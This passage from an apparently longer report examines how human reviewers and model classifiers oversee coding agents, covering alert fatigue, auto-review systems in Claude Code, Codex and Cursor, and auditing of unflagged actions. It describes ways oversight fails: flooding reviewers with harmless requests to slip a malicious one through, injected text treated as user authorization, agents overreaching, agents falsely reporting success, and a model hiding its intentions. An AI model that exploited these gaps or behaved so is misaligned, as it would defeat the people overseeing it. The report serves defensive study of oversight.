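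The nurses seem to have judged from the type of alarm and the patient which alarms could wait. When the alarm signaled a potentially lethal heart rhythm, they came in 1.2 minutes. Prioritizing this way is sensible when 234 of every 235 alarms need no action, but it also means that nurses would respond slowly to an emergency that looked routine.

"Fatigue" can mean at least two things. People may have too much to process at one time, or they may stop responding to a message they have seen too often. The two problems call for different remedies. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tried to separate them using the records of 112 primary care clinicians in New York. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year about recommended care and accepted about a fifth of them.

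In a study of reminders sent to clinicians, each additional reminder per visit made clinicians 30% less likely to accept any given one. Acceptance also fell by 10% for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders didn't decline over the following months, as it should have if clinicians simply got used to ignoring them. The study compares clinicians with each other, so it can't prove causation, and clinicians may be right to dismiss some reminders. But it suggests that crowding many requests into one task and repeating them do more harm than a heavy workload does. A coding agent that asks about twenty similar commands in one session is both crowding and repeating its requests.

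### Looking for something that is hardly ever there

A well-rested reviewer may still miss harm because it is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested this on breast cancer screening in a working hospital. Over nine months, they added 100 sets of X-ray images, half of which showed cancer, to the normal workload of 14 radiologists. They added them slowly enough that cancer stayed rare, at about 1% of cases. Later, six of the same radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases showed cancer.

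The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in normal work and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. All six radiologists found 7 of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the two settings differed in more than the frequency of cancer, but they point out that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real.

People are more likely to miss rarer targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes an airport-screening game in which players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If reviewers of commands behave similarly, a trigger would save them time and also help them catch a larger share of the harmful actions they see. In the example with 10 harmful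 actions in 10,000, the trigger raised the share of harmful actions among those the reviewer saw from 0.1% to 8%, which in the game would move them from the rarer group to the more common one.

When targets become rare, people mostly change how much evidence they demand before reporting one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found that people became much less willing to report a target, by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from other items didn't reliably change. Sensitivity therefore falls while specificity tends to rise, just as if someone had moved a check's cut-off. Small studies found larger shifts than big ones, so selective publication may have inflated the average.

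The shift was larger when people learned after each trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. People who approve an agent's commands get similar feedback, because they approve a command, it runs, and nothing bad seems to happen. This could explain the fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment at least as well as tiredness. A break would help a tired reviewer but would do little for one who has correctly learned that the next command is almost certainly harmless.

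### A model of a reviewer who wears out

If each review makes the next one less reliable, sending more actions to a person can make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, works this out with a simulation. A language model gives each of 125 coding-agent actions a risk score from 0 to 100, and the actions that score above a threshold go to a person. The person's reliability, meaning the chance of stopping a dangerous action, follows this curve:

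Reliability = the larger of 0.2 and 1 − 0.02 × (reviews so far beyond capacity)

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer's accuracy is 100% for the first 25 reviews, falls by two percentage points with each further review, and stays at 20% from the 65th onward. Lowering the threshold for review lets fewer dangerous actions run unreviewed, but the reviewer does more of the reviews while worn out.

| Capacity | Safest share to escalate | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if everything is escalated |
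|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Without reviewer fatigue, the same scores led to the opposite advice, which was to escalate almost everything. Turan set the penalty for letting through the worst actions at 50 times the penalty for a false alarm, and this policy then had the lowest total penalty.

Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to data, and acknowledges that the result follows from that assumption. Some of the model's features look wrong. A fresh reviewer in the model never misses anything, while Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands early in their sessions. The model also has no breaks, so reviewers never recover. Turan deliberately chose hard cases, and 83 of the 125 actions count as dangerous, so the 64% figure doesn't show how much a real team should escalate.

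The result also depends on how good the risk score is. On Turan's curve, every extra review has at least a 20% chance of stopping a dangerous action, so if the score were useless, reviewing everything would still stop the most harm. Escalating fewer actions helps only because the ones left out are mostly harmless and would have used up reviewers' attention. A team with a poor trigger can't make its reviewers more effective just by sending them fewer actions.

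An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among many harmless requests. In the simulation, a cautious policy that escalated 88% of routine actions let the malicious one through 40% of the time after 50 harmless requests. A policy that escalated 26% of routine actions let none through until the attacker had sent about 100 harmless requests. By about 250, its reviewer was as worn out as the cautious policy's reviewer.

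Turan also tested whether reviewers would agree on which actions are dangerous. Three simulated reviewers, language models told to be cautious, pragmatic or strict about compliance, sorted the 125 actions into safe, needing approval, and forbidden. Their agreement was moderate (κ = 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. Real people might agree more or less. But some of a reviewer's apparent misses may reflect a different view of acceptable risk, which a written policy might change but rest will not.

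### Can reviewers be made better?

Evidence from hospitals and rare-target search favors sending people fewer requests, with a larger share that matter. The obvious first step is to cut repeats. Drew and colleagues recommend that monitors sound an alarm for one common rhythm disorder only when it begins and when it ends, instead of throughout. Similarly, an agent could ask once about a set of related deletions. Timing also matters. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study of hospital staff, a clinician who had opened a patient's chart for one purpose described having no interest in an alert about something else.

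Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, propose batch review, in which the agent finishes a logical unit of work and then presents all its changes together. This resembles the plans that users do scrutinize, but it comes too late for irreversible actions. When the user has to approve an action before it runs, the wording of the request could help. To answer "Allow this command?", the user has to work out what a pattern will match. They can answer "This deletes 14 shared branches, 3 of them with unmerged work. Did you mean those too?" without doing so. An ordinary program can produce those numbers. Using a language model's explanation is riskier because, as Mitchell and colleagues warn, explanations can be wrong and can make people trust the agent more than they should.

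They also suggest limiting reviewers' load with enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and shifts for long-running work. A team can look for signs that a reviewer has stopped reading, such as review times that shrink while the approval rate stays the same, or that don't grow when actions become more complex. Tracking reviewers this way is a form of workplace surveillance, and those who know about it may learn to wait before clicking. Training seems to help only a little. After intensive-care nurses received a manual on handling alarms, the share of alarms they dealt with effectively rose from 38.9% to 46.9%, according to *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*.

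Planted test cases are the remedy that has been tested in the most experiments. Airport scanners in many countries already project fictitious weapons into images of real bags and tell the screener afterwards. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this makes people better at finding real targets. Students searched screens of letters for a rare target, and in some blocks the researchers added screens that always contained one, followed by feedback. In an experiment that tracked eye movements, planted cases raised detection of the real targets from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant increase in false alarms. The benefit apparently came from making targets seem more common, and the feedback wasn't essential.

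The improvement did not spread to other kinds of target. When students were looking for either a T or an O and every planted case was a T, they became better at finding Ts but not Os. Planting only dangerous deletions therefore probably would not help reviewers notice more data leaks.

Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, found less encouraging results when they compared planted cases with the Australian practice of having two people read every breast scan. In their experiments, which used simplified images and volunteers, planted cases led people to find more targets but also raise more false alarms. They saw no convincing improvement in people's ability to tell targets from non-targets, and decided against recommending a clinical trial. The experiments were small, with 14 first-stage readers in each. The result fits the finding that rarity changes how much evidence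 people demand before reporting a target, since planted cases would then mainly reverse that change. Planted cases can still be worthwhile when a miss wastes 1,000 minutes and a false alarm wastes 20.

Even in the more favorable study, the gain was under eight percentage points. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of harmful deletions would need to catch about 60% for the five-minute check to be worthwhile, so planted cases alone are unlikely to be enough.

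Planted cases may be more valuable as a measurement. Evans and colleagues suggest their own method as a routine audit, and Mitchell and colleagues would let a missed case trigger a break, a rotation or retraining. If a team's trigger flags 109 actions, 9 of them harmful, adding 20 planted commands that cannot run would take 40 more minutes at two minutes each and raise the share of harmful cases from 8% to 22%. It would also give an estimate of the reviewer's sensitivity, though a rough one, because someone who catches 60% in the long run will usually catch anywhere from 8 to 16 out of 20. Few teams have such an estimate, and without one they can't tell which row of the deletion example's table applies to them.

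### When reassurance stops a reviewer from looking

Reviewers increasingly see an automatic verdict before they begin, such as a risk score or a note that a scan found nothing. Even accurate verdicts can make decisions worse if people stop checking too early because of them. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) show this in *Does AI Help or Harm?* with the example of a doctor who can pay for tests before deciding whether to treat.

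| Patient's condition | Probability | Value of treating |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.3 | +1 |
| Treatment is dangerous | 0.6 | −3 |
| Severe | 0.1 | +3 |

Giving no treatment has a value of zero. Without advice, the doctor finds it worthwhile to run tests. The resulting decisions are worth 0.364 on average and the tests cost 0.244, for a net value of 0.120. If an AI system identifies every severe case perfectly and at no cost, the doctor treats those patients at once, for an average value of 0.300. For everyone else, the chance that treatment is dangerous rises to two thirds, and more testing no longer seems worth its cost. The doctor therefore sends them all home, including the mild cases that tests would have picked out for treatment.

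The value of the decisions has fallen by 17.6%, from 0.364 to 0.300, although the advice was never wrong. The doctor is still better off, because the tests no longer cost anything and the net value has risen from 0.120 to 0.300. This is consistent with the theorem that free information can't hurt an ideal reasoner, because the theorem counts the cost of checking as well as the quality of the decision. Problems arise when the person who would do the checking isn't the one affected by the result. For example, a reviewer who approves a deletion without checking it saves five minutes, but a colleague loses the branch.

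Chen and colleagues prove that, under the kind of information cost they study, advice can't make decisions worse when there are only two possible states, such as harmful and harmless. With three or more states it can, because advice may answer one question and discourage people from asking another. For example, a scan might reliably detect commands that expose passwords and mark everything else as clear. A reviewer who would otherwise have read the whole command may then approve it without finding out whether the branches hold unmerged work. Making the advice more accurate doesn't always help, since decisions can get worse before they get better as the advice improves.

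This is a theoretical result about ideal decision-makers, and Chen and colleagues didn't test it on people. They advise recording what reviewers do after seeing a recommendation, as well as what they decide. A team could log how often reviewers open the list of affected branches before approving a deletion, both when the scan's verdict is visible and when it is hidden. If reviewers open the list much less often when they can see a "clear" verdict, the team could hide the verdict until they have opened it.

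## How do coding agents in use decide what to check?

During 2026, the makers of several coding agents handed routine approvals to a second model, which blocks actions it classifies as too risky, while people handle the decisions that remain. Claude Code's auto mode is the best-documented example, because Anthropic has published its design, its error rates and some data from real sessions. OpenAI's Codex and Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, have close equivalents, both called auto-review.

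### The path of an action through auto mode

Claude Code always allows tools that can't change anything, such as those that read files or search text, and any action the user's own narrow rules permit. It also allows edits to files inside the project, because developers can review and undo them with version control. Anthropic says a classifier checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

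The classifier is a language model that works in two stages. It first gives a one-word verdict, under instructions to lean toward blocking. If it allows the action, the action runs. If it flags the action, it processes the same input again, reasons step by step, and gives the final verdict. The second stage can reuse most of the computation from the first because the input is nearly identical.

Claude Code shows the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's commands. It removes the agent's remarks so that the agent can't argue that "the user implicitly approved this". It also removes the results of the agent's tools, because an attacker might have planted instructions in them. A separate scanner reads those results and warns the agent about suspicious ones. The classifier therefore lacks some useful information. For example, if an agent cancels a job by number, the classifier can't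 tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it. But when Anthropic tried including the remarks and results, the classifier became worse at catching overreach. When given only the commands, it missed the least overreach but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

The branch deletion goes to the classifier because it is a shell command. Under Anthropic's instructions, only what the user has asked for counts as authorized, and "clean up my branches" is too vague to authorize a batch delete. The classifier should therefore block the command without knowing whether any branch holds unmerged work. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code now also gives the classifier the state of the developer's local copy before commands that could discard unsaved changes. This information would not reveal a colleague's unfinished work on the server.

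After a refusal, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach without working around the block. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns the session to manual approval, or ends the run if no user is present. According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code also denies an action if the server checking it returns no verdict, for example because the check timed out.

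### The error rates as a choice about costs

Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overreach missed (52 real actions) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage clears about 95% of the first stage's false alarms, but also about 11% of the overreach the first stage caught. These rates are close to those of the invented five-minute check, which clears 95% of harmless deletions and 10% of harmful ones.

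Whether the second stage is worthwhile depends on how much time each kind of error loses. If 10 of 10,000 actions are harmful, the first stage alone would block about 849 harmless actions and miss 0.7 harmful ones, while both stages together would block 40 and miss 1.7. The second stage therefore avoids about 809 needless blocks but lets through one more harmful action. It is worthwhile as long as a harmful action loses less time than about 780 needless blocks. In the deletion example, a harmful action loses as much time as 50 needless blocks (1,000 minutes against 20), so the second stage is clearly worthwhile.

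That calculation assumes that somebody does the blocked cleanup by hand. Anthropic says that a false alarm in auto mode leads to a single retry, after which the agent usually finds another way. If a retry takes one minute, a harmful deletion is as bad as 1,000 needless blocks, and the first stage alone would be slightly better. However, the limit on refusals favors using the second stage too. The first stage alone blocks 8.5% of harmless actions, so a session would reach 20 refusals after about 235 such actions, and the user would have to approve commands by hand again. With both stages, the rate falls to 0.4%, and reaching the limit would take about 5,000 harmless actions.

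A setting that suits ordinary coding may also be too lenient for riskier work. 780 needless blocks at 20 minutes each waste 260 hours, but a command that destroys a production database could easily do more harm than losing that time.

The 17% is a rough estimate. If it represents 9 misses out of 52, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or a later review flagged it, so the set leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic also tuned the first stage on this set, which probably makes the 6.6% too optimistic. The classifier now runs by default on a newer model than it did in March, so its current error rates may differ.

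In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but misjudged the user's consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of changes) hasn't asked the agent to overwrite the shared history. The classifier may also treat one earlier approval as permission for similar actions. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewriting the instructions, but the drawbacks of every rewrite outweighed its benefits.

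### Did auto mode reduce harm in real sessions?

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans on August 14, 2026, and has since extended this to interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan. The main evidence from real use is still Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions, in which serious unrequested harm occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was lower in auto mode at every level of severity Anthropic tested, so the difference doesn't depend on how the company defined "serious".

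The comparison is observational, and some users may have chosen manual approval, as Anthropic recommends, for work where a mistake would do the most damage. Medical researchers face the same problem when doctors give a drug mainly to the sickest patients, because the drug can then appear to make them worse.

The percentages could also mislead because Anthropic examined only flagged sessions, and its safety systems may flag the two modes at different rates. Suppose they flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto-mode sessions. Out of 100,000 sessions in each mode, 63 manual sessions and 72 auto-mode sessions would then contain serious harm, making auto mode look slightly worse. This reversal occurs whenever the systems flag auto-mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones.

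If the model that graded the harm misjudges the same actions as the classifier, it will also miss some of the harm that auto mode let through. Some of the harm in manual-approval sessions may also come from commands that nobody reviewed, because many users had broad "allow" rules and 62% had at some point either switched off prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

Session length probably biases the comparison the other way. Auto-mode sessions run longer without interruption, so they may contain more actions, and the gap per action could be larger than the gap per session. Only a trial that assigned the mode at random and also followed up unflagged sessions could separate the classifier's effect from these differences.

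### How Codex and Cursor differ

Codex requires review when an action would go outside its sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the operating system usually confines the agent to the current workspace, and network access is off by default. Actions within those limits run without review. To go beyond them, the agent has to make a request, which a separate reviewing agent approves or denies. The branch deletion would need such a request because it changes a server.

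| | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs without review | Reading, searching, edits inside the project | Anything the sandbox permits | Many commands on allowed lists or in a sandbox |
| What the reviewer reads | User's messages, agent's commands | Also the agent's visible messages and tool results | The action in context, and project files if needed |
| Limit on refusals | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews in a turn | None reported |
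| Published refusal rate | 0.4% of harmless actions | About 1% of reviewed actions | About 4% of reviewed actions |

The refusal rates don't show which system is strictest, because each reviewer handles a different selection of actions. A system that lets more routine actions run without review leaves its reviewer with a larger share of risky ones.

Codex's reviewer can also run read-only checks, though OpenAI's *Auto-review* says it rarely does. It could therefore check what the code branches contain before deciding, which Claude Code's classifier can't do. But it also reads the agent's arguments and any hostile text in the tool results, both of which Anthropic deliberately keeps from its classifier. A user can override a refusal for one retry of the exact action, but the reviewer can still refuse the retry if the policy doesn't allow an override.

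In Trębacz and colleagues' snapshot of 10,000 actions, the agent found a safer way to continue after 4 of the 7 refusals and asked the user about the other 3. In their tests, the reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved and refused 90.3% of synthetic overreaching actions. It also refused 99.3% of planted attacks that ran hostile code or sent data out, but only 90.2% when the test included destructive deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues say the reviewer mostly allowed the missed cases because they weren't serious enough, and that researchers often agreed.

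Those figures imply a lower miss rate than auto mode's 17%, but Trębacz and colleagues used synthetic cases, while Anthropic took the 52 actions from real sessions. Auto mode also did better on synthetic cases, missing 5.7% of the data leaks.

Cursor's reviewer is a small model that can open files before deciding whether to allow an action, because the safety of a command that runs a script depends on what the script does. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, describe testing it on 6,122 labeled actions from about 12 hours of internal work, along with synthetic dangerous cases. They ran cases repeatedly and took mixed results, such as allowing an action six times and blocking it four times, as a sign that the policy was too vague. They found that models with less reasoning weren't always faster, because a model that struggled with the policy could spend longer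 reaching a worse answer.

Auto-review is now the default for new Cursor users, and it interrupts the user at least once in about 7% of the chats that use it. Gomes and McPeak don't report how many harmful actions the reviewer misses. The low interruption rate shows that the system is convenient, but not that it catches harmful actions, since a reviewer that approved everything would interrupt even less.

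### What outside tests found

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, worked with Anthropic to insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to strengthen the classifier, and Apollo withheld others for a second test. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The new version caught about half of the withheld attacks that the old version had missed, so the improvement wasn't limited to attacks Anthropic had seen.

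Anthropic also commissioned a company called Trajectory Labs to test resistance to prompt injection, with 72 attacks run ten times each.

| | With automatic review | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models (average) | 0% | 0.09% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 5.83% | 19.03% |

None of the attacks worked in auto mode, but hardly any worked on the unprotected Claude models either. If the 0.09% success rate covers the same three models, about 2 of 2,160 attempts succeeded, so the test provides very little evidence about what the classifier adds. In Codex, automatic review stopped roughly two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The test left out safeguards in both companies' own browser tools, and OpenAI has since released a new version of auto-review.

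*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a study independent of both companies, measured how many unnecessary actions a safeguard would permit. It took 97 tasks in banking, travel and office work from the AgentDojo benchmark and generated actions that each task didn't need, such as redirecting a payment the user hadn't mentioned. It weighted each action by its potential harm, from 1 for a simple read to 27 for an irreversible action that involves money or other people. A safeguard that allows every unnecessary action scores 1.

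| Safeguard | Unnecessary actions allowed (weighted) | Fall in tasks completed (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode | 0.30 | 3.4 |
| AC4A | 0.11 | 35.1 |
| Progent | 0.10 | 0.0 |
| CaMeL | 0.09 | 21.6 |
| Permission Assistant | 0.08 | 11.3 |

A list of the tools each task needs, with no limits on how the agent uses them, would score 0.36, only a little worse than auto mode. Progent, which writes a set of permissions for each task and updates it as the agent works, allowed a third as much as auto mode without reducing the number of tasks completed. In this test, an agent could do its work with far fewer permissions than auto mode gave it.

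The result doesn't mean that auto mode would permit 30% of harmful coding actions, because its designers meant it to stop dangerous actions, and many unnecessary ones are harmless. The tasks also weren't coding tasks, and Sharma and colleagues could score only the actions that the agent agreed to propose. They also found that auto mode allowed every action when they put the instruction to take it in the user's message, which fits the classifier's design of treating the user's words as authorization. Text that reaches the agent as a user's message can therefore authorize almost anything.

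Willison considers auto mode better than constant prompts, but notes that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's tester study. He wants more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results, and would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm. An independent stress test with deliberately ambiguous requests found further misses (see "How can harm on the unchecked branch be found?").

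### Rules that users write themselves

Users can also decide in advance what to check. Claude Code lets them write rules that allow an action, deny it, or require a prompt. The program enforces these rules, which makes them stronger than an instruction to the model such as "never delete shared branches". According to Anthropic's configuration guide, deny and ask rules apply before the classifier runs. If a developer wrote an ask rule for commands that delete remote code branches, the prompt would therefore appear even if the classifier would have allowed the command.

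A rule that allows too many commands keeps the trigger from working. In auto mode, Claude Code sets aside rules that permit nearly any command, such as a rule allowing everything that starts with "python", because those commands would otherwise never reach the classifier. OpenAI advises Codex users to add narrow exceptions for specific commands and folders if too many harmless actions go to review. For instance, a rule that allows one project's test command removes a frequent review request without allowing everything else.

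Writing good rules is harder than it looks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action. For a second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to them, including all 7 that overreached. A third group set rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

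People who had to approve or block each action blocked about 60% of overreaching actions, those with a model's help blocked 54%, and those who wrote their own rules blocked 40%. The last group had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", so most decisions still came to them as prompts, and they approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Of the 148 overreaching actions that ran in this group, people had approved 133 and "allow" rules had allowed 15.

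Broad categories explain part of the problem, since a ban on all spending would also have stopped purchases the user wanted. But every private-data action in the study was overreach, and 23 of the 35 participants still chose "ask" for that category. Yan can't explain why the rules group approved more than the others. After correction for multiple comparisons, only its difference from the group that approved every action was statistically reliable. Yan also added participants to the rules group after random assignment ended, although the original participants alone gave a similar result. Developers might write better rules for their own projects, but an "ask" rule protects them only if they answer the prompt well.

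### What the makers still leave to people

Anthropic recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and its documentation warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety". OpenAI describes auto-review as an addition to good sandboxing and monitoring. Trębacz and colleagues add that auto-review doesn't protect against a model that hides its intentions, which could make a request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox, where actions aren't reviewed.

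It is difficult to follow this advice just by switching auto mode off, because people stopped few dangerous commands when they saw a stream of prompts. A team could instead keep auto mode for ordinary work and write ask rules only for production commands, so that people see few prompts, and only for actions that matter.

Anthropic's developers also review code after the agent has written it. Wang (2026) explains in *How the Claude Code team does code review* that they look for the least human review time that doesn't increase incidents or the number of reversed changes. This is a practical way to decide how much to review when mistakes show up quickly and the team can undo them. It would be a poor guide for reviewing a bulk deletion, because the work may be gone by the time the incident is counted.

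## How can harm on the unchecked branch be found?

Counting incidents, as the Claude Code team does, reveals only the harm that somebody notices. The same problem applies to every action that a trigger doesn't flag. The log records whether a flagged action was harmful once a reviewer has checked it, but an unflagged action runs without review, so a missed harmful action looks the same in the log as a harmless one.

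Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent takes 10,000 actions, the trigger flags 100 of them, and reviewers find that 20 are harmful.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Not flagged | ? | ? | 9,900 |

The team knows that one flag in five is correct. But it can't calculate sensitivity, which is 20 divided by the number of harmful actions on both branches, because nobody has counted the harmful actions on the unflagged branch. If the team uses only the actions it checked, it gets a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%, because the trigger flagged every action in the review records, whether harmful or harmless.

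### The same gap in medicine, lending and bail

Medical researchers call this *verification bias*, and Begg and Greenes published a method to correct for it in 1983. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose PSA is above a cut-off, so they learn little about cancer in the men below it. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* points out that the definitive test may be invasive or expensive, so doctors have good reasons not to give it to everyone. The researchers who tested YEARS in Dutch primary care avoided the problem by following up every patient, scanned or not.

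Verification bias is easy to overlook. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, in which 26% had the bias without their authors recognizing it. A later review of 112 studies in major journals found the bias in 54%.

A milder version occurs when researchers verify both groups but use a weaker method for people who test negative. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans in which 131 patients had normal or nearly normal results. Only 57 had the definitive test for a clot, and for the other 74 the researchers relied on whether signs of a clot appeared later. This makes both sensitivity and specificity look too high. A team does the same if it examines flagged actions closely and waits for complaints about the rest.

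In machine learning, Lakkaraju and colleagues described the *selective labels* problem in 2017, using bail decisions. If a judge detains a defendant, nobody finds out whether that person would have returned for trial (*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, 2025). Lenders have the same problem because they see repayment or default only on the loans they make (*Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, 2020).

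Unflagged agent actions are easier to study than rejected loans. A rejected loan has no outcome, but an unflagged deletion happened, and someone can find out what it deleted while the logs and backups last. Blocked actions are the ones that resemble rejected loans, because nobody can observe what they would have done.

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) offers a partial remedy. When several decision-makers handle similar cases under different rules, one might label a case that another would leave unlabeled. A team could randomly assign sessions to a strict or a lenient trigger and compare how much harm reviewers find. This would reveal harm that only the strict trigger flags, but not harm that both miss.

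### What 300 random audits can show

The direct remedy is a random audit. The team randomly selects 300 of the 9,900 unflagged actions, and reviewers examine what each one did. If 3 are harmful, that is 1% of the sample, which implies about 99 harmful actions among the 9,900.

Sensitivity = 20 / (20 + 9,900 × 3/300) = 20/119 = 17%

Begg and Greenes's correction uses the same arithmetic. The trigger is still informative because a flagged action is 20 times as likely to be harmful as an unflagged one, but it misses about five in six harmful actions. If the team had relied on complaints instead, and colleagues had reported 5 of the 99 misses, it would have calculated a sensitivity of 20/25, or 80%.

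The 17% sensitivity is a rough estimate because it is based on only three harmful actions in the sample. With two, it would have been 23%, and with four, 13%. The 95% confidence interval for the share of unflagged actions that are harmful runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%, so the sensitivity could be from 7% to 49%. The simulation study that used the PSA example deals with this situation of few false negatives, which is usual when harm is rare. The audit is still informative, because even 49% is far below the 90% that the team might have hoped for.

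With the figures from the deletion example, a five-minute check is worthwhile when the chance of harm is above 0.67%. The audit's estimate of that chance for unflagged actions is 1%, so the trigger may be missing actions that the team should check. However, the interval around the estimate includes 0.67%, so the team would need more audits to be sure.

All this assumes that the auditors are right. If they overlook half the harmful actions on both branches, the estimated sensitivity is still 17%, although there is twice as much harm as they found. But people tend to find a smaller share of targets when targets are rarer, so auditors probably overlook more on the unflagged branch, which makes the trigger look better than it is. False alarms there make it look worse. An auditor with 95% specificity would wrongly call about 15 of the 300 actions harmful, five times the number of real cases, so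 somebody has to confirm each finding.

A team can get a more precise estimate from the same number of audits by sampling suspicious actions more heavily. Suppose that 81 of the 99 misses are among the 900 unflagged actions with the highest risk scores, and 18 are among the other 9,000. The team audits 150 actions from each group, multiplies the number of harmful actions it finds by 6 in the first group and by 60 in the second, and adds the results. The standard error of the estimated number of misses is 38, compared with 56 for a plain random sample of 300 actions. A plain random sample would need about 630 audits to match that precision. The team still has to audit some low-scoring actions, because it would otherwise rely entirely on the score to judge them.

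### When the audits find nothing

If a team audits 300 actions and finds no harm, the rate of harm is probably below 1%, but it may not be zero. If the true rate is r, the chance of drawing n harmless actions in a row is (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when r is about 3/n. After n clean audits, the team can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), a study of AI models that judge answers, people reviewed 25 apparent false alarms and found that none really were false alarms. The same rule gives an upper limit of 12% on the share that really are.

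A rate of 1% would mean 99 misses among the 9,900 actions, as many as the poor trigger has in the example. A team that audits 300 actions and finds no misses therefore can't be confident that its trigger's sensitivity is better than 17%.

How many clean audits are enough depends on how bad the harm is.

| Rate to rule out | Clean audits needed | Time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 10 hours |
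| 0.67% (lower threshold for the deletion) | 450 | 15 hours |
| 0.07% (the same, with harm ten times worse) | 4,500 | 150 hours |
| 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 30,000 | 1,000 hours |

One harmful action in the sample raises the last requirement from 30,000 audits to about 47,000. Random audits are therefore a practical way to discover that a trigger is bad, but showing that severe harm is rare takes very many of them.

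### Tests in which every outcome is known

On a benchmark, researchers already know which cases are bad, so they can directly count the ones a detector misses. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents that report success on tasks they haven't completed. When a small statistical detector flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, it caught 72% of these false successes. A reviewer who checked only the flagged runs would have found that half were false successes, but would not have learned that the detector missed 28% of all false successes. The best language-model judge caught 13% when it flagged the same share of runs, hardly more than the 10% that random selection would catch.

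A benchmark can also show how much harm a trigger misses that checking everything would catch. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) tested a language model auditor with and without a gate that chose which of the agents' actions to audit.

| | Unsafe runs detected | Safe runs flagged | Audits per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 |
| Untuned gate | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 |
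| Tuned gate | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 |

The untuned gate saved less than a fifth of the audits but lost more than half of the detections. The tuned gate did much better, but the researchers also tuned the auditor's instructions, so the improvement can't be attributed to the gate's rules alone. A team can run a similar comparison on its own work by turning the trigger off in a random sample of sessions and checking every action in them.

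### A stress test of auto mode

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the first independent evaluation of Claude Code's auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests. They wrote 128 prompts asking the agent to delete old code branches, cancel jobs on a computing cluster, restart services or delete stored files. The prompts varied in how explicit the request was, how many targets it could cover and how much was at stake. For each prompt, a fixed rule determined which targets the user had authorized. The researchers then judged all 253 actions that changed something and found 142 of them unsafe.

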